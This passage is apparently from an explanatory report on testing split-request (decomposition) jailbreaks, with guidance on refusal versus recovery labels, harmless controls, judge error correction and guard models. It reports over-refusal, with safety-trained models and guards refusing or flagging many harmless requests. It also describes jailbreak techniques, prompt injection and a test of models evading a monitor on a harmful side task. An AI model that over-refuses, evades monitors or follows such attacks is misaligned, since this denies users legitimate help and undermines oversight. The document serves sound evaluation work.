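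Weak models' trouble with split requests therefore does not seem unique to splitting. Qwen2.5-3B's failures on split requests resemble those of the weakest models under Crescendo. In both cases, the weaker model is safer only when it has trouble following the attack.

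## How should decomposition attacks be tested across models of different capability?

A success rate does not show whether a model refused a split request or failed to follow it, so testers need to measure refusal and recovery separately. For example, a tester might make 200 attempts on each of two models, using the same split requests, and have people sort the responses into four groups.

| Response | Small model | Large model |
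|---|---|---|
| Complied with the request | 54 | 76 |
| Refused | 6 | 114 |
| Answered a different question | 110 | 7 |
| Gave no coherent answer | 30 | 3 |

If we assume for now that the models had recovered every request they refused, the small model recovered 60 requests and the large one 190. If all the compliant answers are usable, the attack succeeded on 27% of attempts against the small model and 38% against the large one. The lower success rate makes the small model look safer, even though it complied with 90% of the requests it recovered and the large model with only 40%.

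The small model's low success rate depends on how hard the split was. If an easier split let it recover 180 of the 200 requests and it complied as often as before, the attack would succeed 162 times, a rate of 81%. An easier split could raise the large model's success rate only a little, because even if it recovered all 200 requests, it would comply with only 40% of them.

The difference in success rates is also more uncertain relative to its size. If the attempts are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 20 percentage points, compared with 40 to 60 for the difference in compliance given recovery.

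### What to record for each attempt

Separate labels let a developer see how often the safety training was tested. The small model faced a recognisable harmful request in only 60 of 200 attempts. The other 140 responses don't show whether it would refuse one, but a tester whose only labels were "safe" and "unsafe" would count them all as safe.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that early jailbreak benchmarks often included vague or unanswerable questions and overestimated how much a poor answer would help someone do harm. Their own evaluator agreed better with human judgments. In the conference version, they explained the overestimates by noting that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Nikolić and colleagues later named this loss the jailbreak tax.

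Compliance and usefulness also need separate labels. Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a response as harmful if the model tried to fulfil the request, even if the instructions would not work. This rule is right for measuring c, but a tester who wants to know what an attacker gains must also measure a.

Graders who know the original request may read it into a vague reply. One precaution is to have them write down which question each reply answers before they see the request, then compare the two. This way, they would correctly classify a reply about keeping houseplants alive in a cold kitchen, even though it shares several words with the question about sourdough.

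### Controls, difficulty and written steps

Each harmful request should have a harmless control on a similar subject, with the same number of fragments in the same format. The control makes it possible to estimate r without interpreting refusals. If the small model recovers 30% of the harmless requests and the attack succeeds on 27% of the harmful ones, the model complies with about 90% (0.27 / 0.30) of the harmful requests it recovers, assuming its answers are usable. Fu and colleagues, who used such controls, caution that success on a harmless request does not directly show how the model processed the harmful one.

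The controls also show whether a model has become too reluctant to answer. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with extra safety training. Both responded safely to every plainly stated harmful request. When the model had to infer the request, the rate of safe responses rose from 34.2% to 82.3% for one version and 55.0% for the other. But refusals of ordinary harmless questions also rose, from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4% respectively, so some of the improvement may be general caution. These harmless questions were not split, so a better check would use harmless requests split in the same way as the harmful ones.

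A tester should also use several levels of difficulty, from the whole request to a few large fragments to many small ones, because an attacker can choose among them. When Handa and colleagues made their cipher harder, GPT-4o went from being the hardest of four models to break to being the easiest. The fairest way to compare models is by each one's worst result across the levels.

Varying the difficulty also tests the prediction of 81% for the small model, which depends on compliance staying at 90%. Compliance could fall because an easier split may also make the harm more obvious. If it fell to 30%, the model would fulfil 54 of its 180 recovered requests, and the success rate would still be 27%. Huang and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off with their easiest codes.

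For the same reason, the tester should run each split with and without permission to write out the joined question. Writing it out can help a weak model join the fragments, but it can also make a refusal more likely.

Other differences in wording also affect the results. None of the ten phrasings that Zhu and colleagues tried was the best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks. They took the best result for each jailbreak, which imitates an attacker who looks for the wording that works, but it overstates success because the best result is partly luck. If ten wordings each had a true success rate of 50%, and a tester tried each on 100 questions with independent errors, the best would score about 58% on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing the wording on one half of the questions and measuring its success on the other.

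### Checking the judge on each model

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look more dangerous than the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with a formula that includes both kinds of mistake:

measured rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

Here s is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second model it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

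If people check a random sample of the judge's decisions for each model, the tester can estimate t and f and solve for the true rate:

s = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the second model, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. The correction becomes unstable when t and f are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. With only 200 attempts per model, people could label every response and avoid the problem.

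In the invented example, a judge that wrongly flags 30% of the irrelevant and incoherent answers, and makes no other mistakes, would reverse the ranking. The measured rates would be 48% for the small model and 39.5% for the large one.

Automated judges can be less reliable on some models than on others. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared automated judges with people on five models and found that a GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Llama Guard wrongly flagged many harmless answers. Two newer judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. In the Jigsaw Puzzles study, the judge's agreement with the reference labels was lowest for GPT-4o-mini.

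*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four automatic judges were on average only slightly better than chance, and that responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. These figures understate the judges' overall accuracy, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easily judged refusals. But doubtful successes are the most important responses to judge correctly when a weak model may have answered the wrong question.

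Using several judges does not solve the problem, because the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still consistently wrong. A more capable judge may not help either. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that smaller open models sometimes matched or beat expensive leading ones. It also found that some judges missed subtle violations in long conversations, while others flagged conversations that researchers had corrected. The only safe course is to check the chosen judge against human judgments for each target model and each kind of split.

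### Attempts and questions

Suppose the 200 attempts consist of five attempts at each of 40 requests. The small model's 54 successes could then come from as few as 11 requests or from all 40, and the large model's 76 from as few as 16 or from all 40. Readers can't tell which from the rate per attempt. If testers publish the number of successes for each request, readers can calculate the rates per attempt and per request, and see whether the failures cluster on particular requests, as they did for GPT-4o-mini.

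Studies are comparable only if they count attempts in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts per request and another had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

Repetition can make even plain requests look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, though with a different judge. A test of split requests should therefore include the unsplit request with the same number of attempts.

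Part of that 83% may also come from requests that were never very harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten of the 160 that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. Such requests also make the labels in a split test less reliable, because a model may recover the question and answer it fully without doing harm.

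Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison it appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after a correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for a request instead of stopping at the first.

### Which requests did the model recover?

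Compliance given recovery also has a weakness, because the two models recovered different requests. The requests the small model reassembled may have been milder than the rest, perhaps because they used common words. The table divides the 200 attempts equally between mild and severe requests and keeps the totals from the first example.

| Requests | Small: recovered | Small: complied | Large: recovered | Large: complied |
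|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (100 attempts) | 55 | 51 | 98 | 66 |
| Severe (100 attempts) | 5 | 3 | 92 | 10 |

The small model complied with 93% of the mild requests it recovered, and the large model with 67%. This 25-point gap is half the overall gap of 50 points. The rest arose because nearly half of the requests the large model recovered were severe, and it refused most of those.

The same problem affects the prediction for an easier split. Suppose the small model recovered 95 mild and 85 severe requests and still complied with 93% of the mild ones and 60% of the severe ones. It would fulfil about 139 requests, a success rate of 70% instead of 81%. But the 60% comes from only five severe requests, so the tester can't reliably estimate how often the small model complies with them.

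Comparing the models only on requests that both recovered would remove some of this bias but leave very few severe requests. A split that is easier to reassemble is more informative, because the small model then recovers nearly all of them and has to either answer or refuse.

Counting every refusal as a sign of understanding, as Gibbs and colleagues did, can make r too high and c too low. Suppose the large model makes clear what it is refusing in only 64 of its 114 refusals. It then recovered between 140 and 190 requests, so its compliance given recovery lies between 40% and 54%. Its success rate is 38% in either case, so the uncertainty affects only the explanation for that rate. The tester should publish the range, which the harmless controls can help to narrow.

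### Testing both kinds of reassembly

A model that cannot join fragments may still answer the separate questions well, so a tester should use the same harmful goals to test both reassembly by the model and reassembly outside it. Liao and colleagues provide a good design for the outside test, varying only the target model and labeling partial refusals separately.

The tester also needs a baseline for the combining model alone, like the one Brown and colleagues use to measure misuse uplift. Suppose the combining model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly alone, 36 with a small target's help and 70 with a large target's help. The small target adds 6 correct answers and the large one adds 40. Reporting only the 36 would make the small target look much more useful to the attacker than it is.

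Testing each model alone can also miss the kind of paired attack described in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. A developer who releases models of several sizes should therefore test the small model as a helper to the large one. A small model that reassembles split requests poorly could still help in such an attack, because it may receive its part of the task in plain language.

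### Failed recovery as a safety argument

If a model fails to reassemble a split request, that can lower the risk from that attack, but it is a poor reason to call the model safe. The protection may disappear if the attacker splits the request in a way that is easier to reassemble or writes a better prompt, as it did when Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-3B using ordinary sentences.

The protection that comes from a small model's failure to reassemble split requests may also disappear with the next model. If a developer raises the small model's recovery rate from 30% to 80% and its compliance rate stays at 90%, the attack's success rate rises from 27% to 72%.

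Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend that *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, should not assume that a jailbreak will make a leading model much less capable. The strongest attack they tested reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 by only about 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the filters on the three models that had them.

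The argument is stronger if the model cannot do the harmful task even when the request is clear and nothing makes it refuse, because rearranging the request will not supply the knowledge or skill the model lacks. A tester can check whether the model lacks the ability by using harmless tasks of similar difficulty or a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The conclusion still applies only to that model and the tools it had during the test.

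Anthropic (2026) shows why the reason for a low score matters. The company tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor couldn't see the models' reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. According to Anthropic, Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts. A more capable successor with similar training might also decline often, but there is much less reason to expect that it would be caught as often.

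### What a small model's result says about a larger sibling

If a small model can join the fragments, a larger one from the same family usually can too, so a small model's success is a useful warning. Its failure is little evidence that the larger model will also fail. The warning can also be wrong, since Llama 3.1 8B decoded slightly more of the requests written in one easy code than the 70-billion-parameter version did.

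Developers more often reason from the stronger model to the weaker one. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's higher thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and concluded that the less capable Haiku 5.5 did not either. Because Haiku is not among its most advanced models, the company tested its chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, without the human experts and participants used in some other tests. Such an inference is reasonable when the less capable model is weaker in every relevant way, but Haiku did better than two of the larger models on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

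A model's capability does not reliably predict whether it will refuse more or less often than another model. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of a set of harmful computer tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%. But when attackers hid instructions in material that the models read, they succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku and 1.0% of the time against Opus. A developer therefore has to measure refusals separately for each model and each kind of attack.

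Anthropic and OpenAI both apply strong safeguards to their smaller models. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as the larger Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, with safeguards adapted to each model. These safeguard decisions concern what the models can do once they comply, so the decisions don't depend on a small model failing to understand an attack.

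Tests over several messages are closer to split requests. In Anthropic's tests of harmful election requests, a simulated user tried over several messages to get the model to break the rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of conversations through the developer interface and 98% on the company's own site, the highest rates of any recent model Anthropic tested. Small models can evidently do well in conversation, but a similar score on split requests could not be attributed to good judgment without the four labels.

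### The guard has to understand the request too

A guard model that screens messages has the same problem as the target model. Individual fragments may contain nothing harmful, and screening them together requires the guard to infer their combined meaning.

Gibbs and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as guards against their encoded requests, using each model in NeMo Guardrails, a published filtering system, and in a simpler judge of their own. The table gives the percentage of attacks each guard missed and the percentage of harmless requests it flagged. The harmless requests were also encoded and sent over several turns, and some, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse, contained alarming words. Where access to the earlier conversation changed a guard's result, the table gives the result without access and then with it.

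| Guard | Split attacks missed | Single-message attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo with GPT-3.5 | 45.5 / 62.2 | 50.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| NeMo with GPT-4 | 0 | 51.8 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Own judge with GPT-3.5 | 5.2 / 17.5 | 27.2 | 6.4 | 77.1 |
| Own judge with GPT-4 | 0 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 35.7 |

NeMo with GPT-4 stopped every split attack, but only because it stopped almost everything. The team's own judge with GPT-4 did far better and rarely flagged ordinary harmless requests. With GPT-3.5, the same judge flagged more than three-quarters of the harmless requests that contained alarming words, so it seems to have reacted more to the words than to their meaning. Both GPT-3.5 guards missed more attacks when they were given the earlier conversation, although it should have helped them connect the split requests.

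The split and single-message columns are not quite comparable because Gibbs and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the guard flagged any message in the conversation. The guard therefore had several chances to catch a split attack but only one to catch a single-message attack. This rule also gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm when a conversation has several messages.

A larger guard can detect fewer harmful tasks than a smaller one. Liao and colleagues gave guards a question along with others from the same hidden task, and asked whether the task was harmful. With five related questions, the Qwen3 guard with 4 billion parameters caught 73.4% of the harmful tasks, the 8-billion version 76.8%, and the 14-billion version only 62.3%. The largest guard flagged tasks least readily, but 99.1% of the tasks it flagged were harmful, compared with 89.8% for the smallest.

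The 14-billion-parameter guard may have understood the tasks as well as the others but required stronger evidence before calling them harmful, or it may have failed to work out some of them. Liao and colleagues asked the guards to infer the underlying task before giving a verdict, so a tester could grade the inference and the verdict separately, as with a target model. Comparing guards at the same false-alarm rate would also help.

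False alarms matter a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are attacks, and a guard catches them all but also flags 2.1% of the rest, which is the false-alarm rate of the best guard in the table. It will flag about 2,100 innocent conversations, and fewer than one alarm in 20 will be real.

A developer may want to use a small, cheap model to guard a large one, but the small model may fail to reassemble requests that the large one can follow. In the invented example, the large model complied with 76 split requests. If the small model screened the same fragments and recovered 30% of those requests, or about 23, it could flag the other 53 only by reacting to individual words or the odd format. The harmless controls would show how many innocent requests it stopped for the same reasons.
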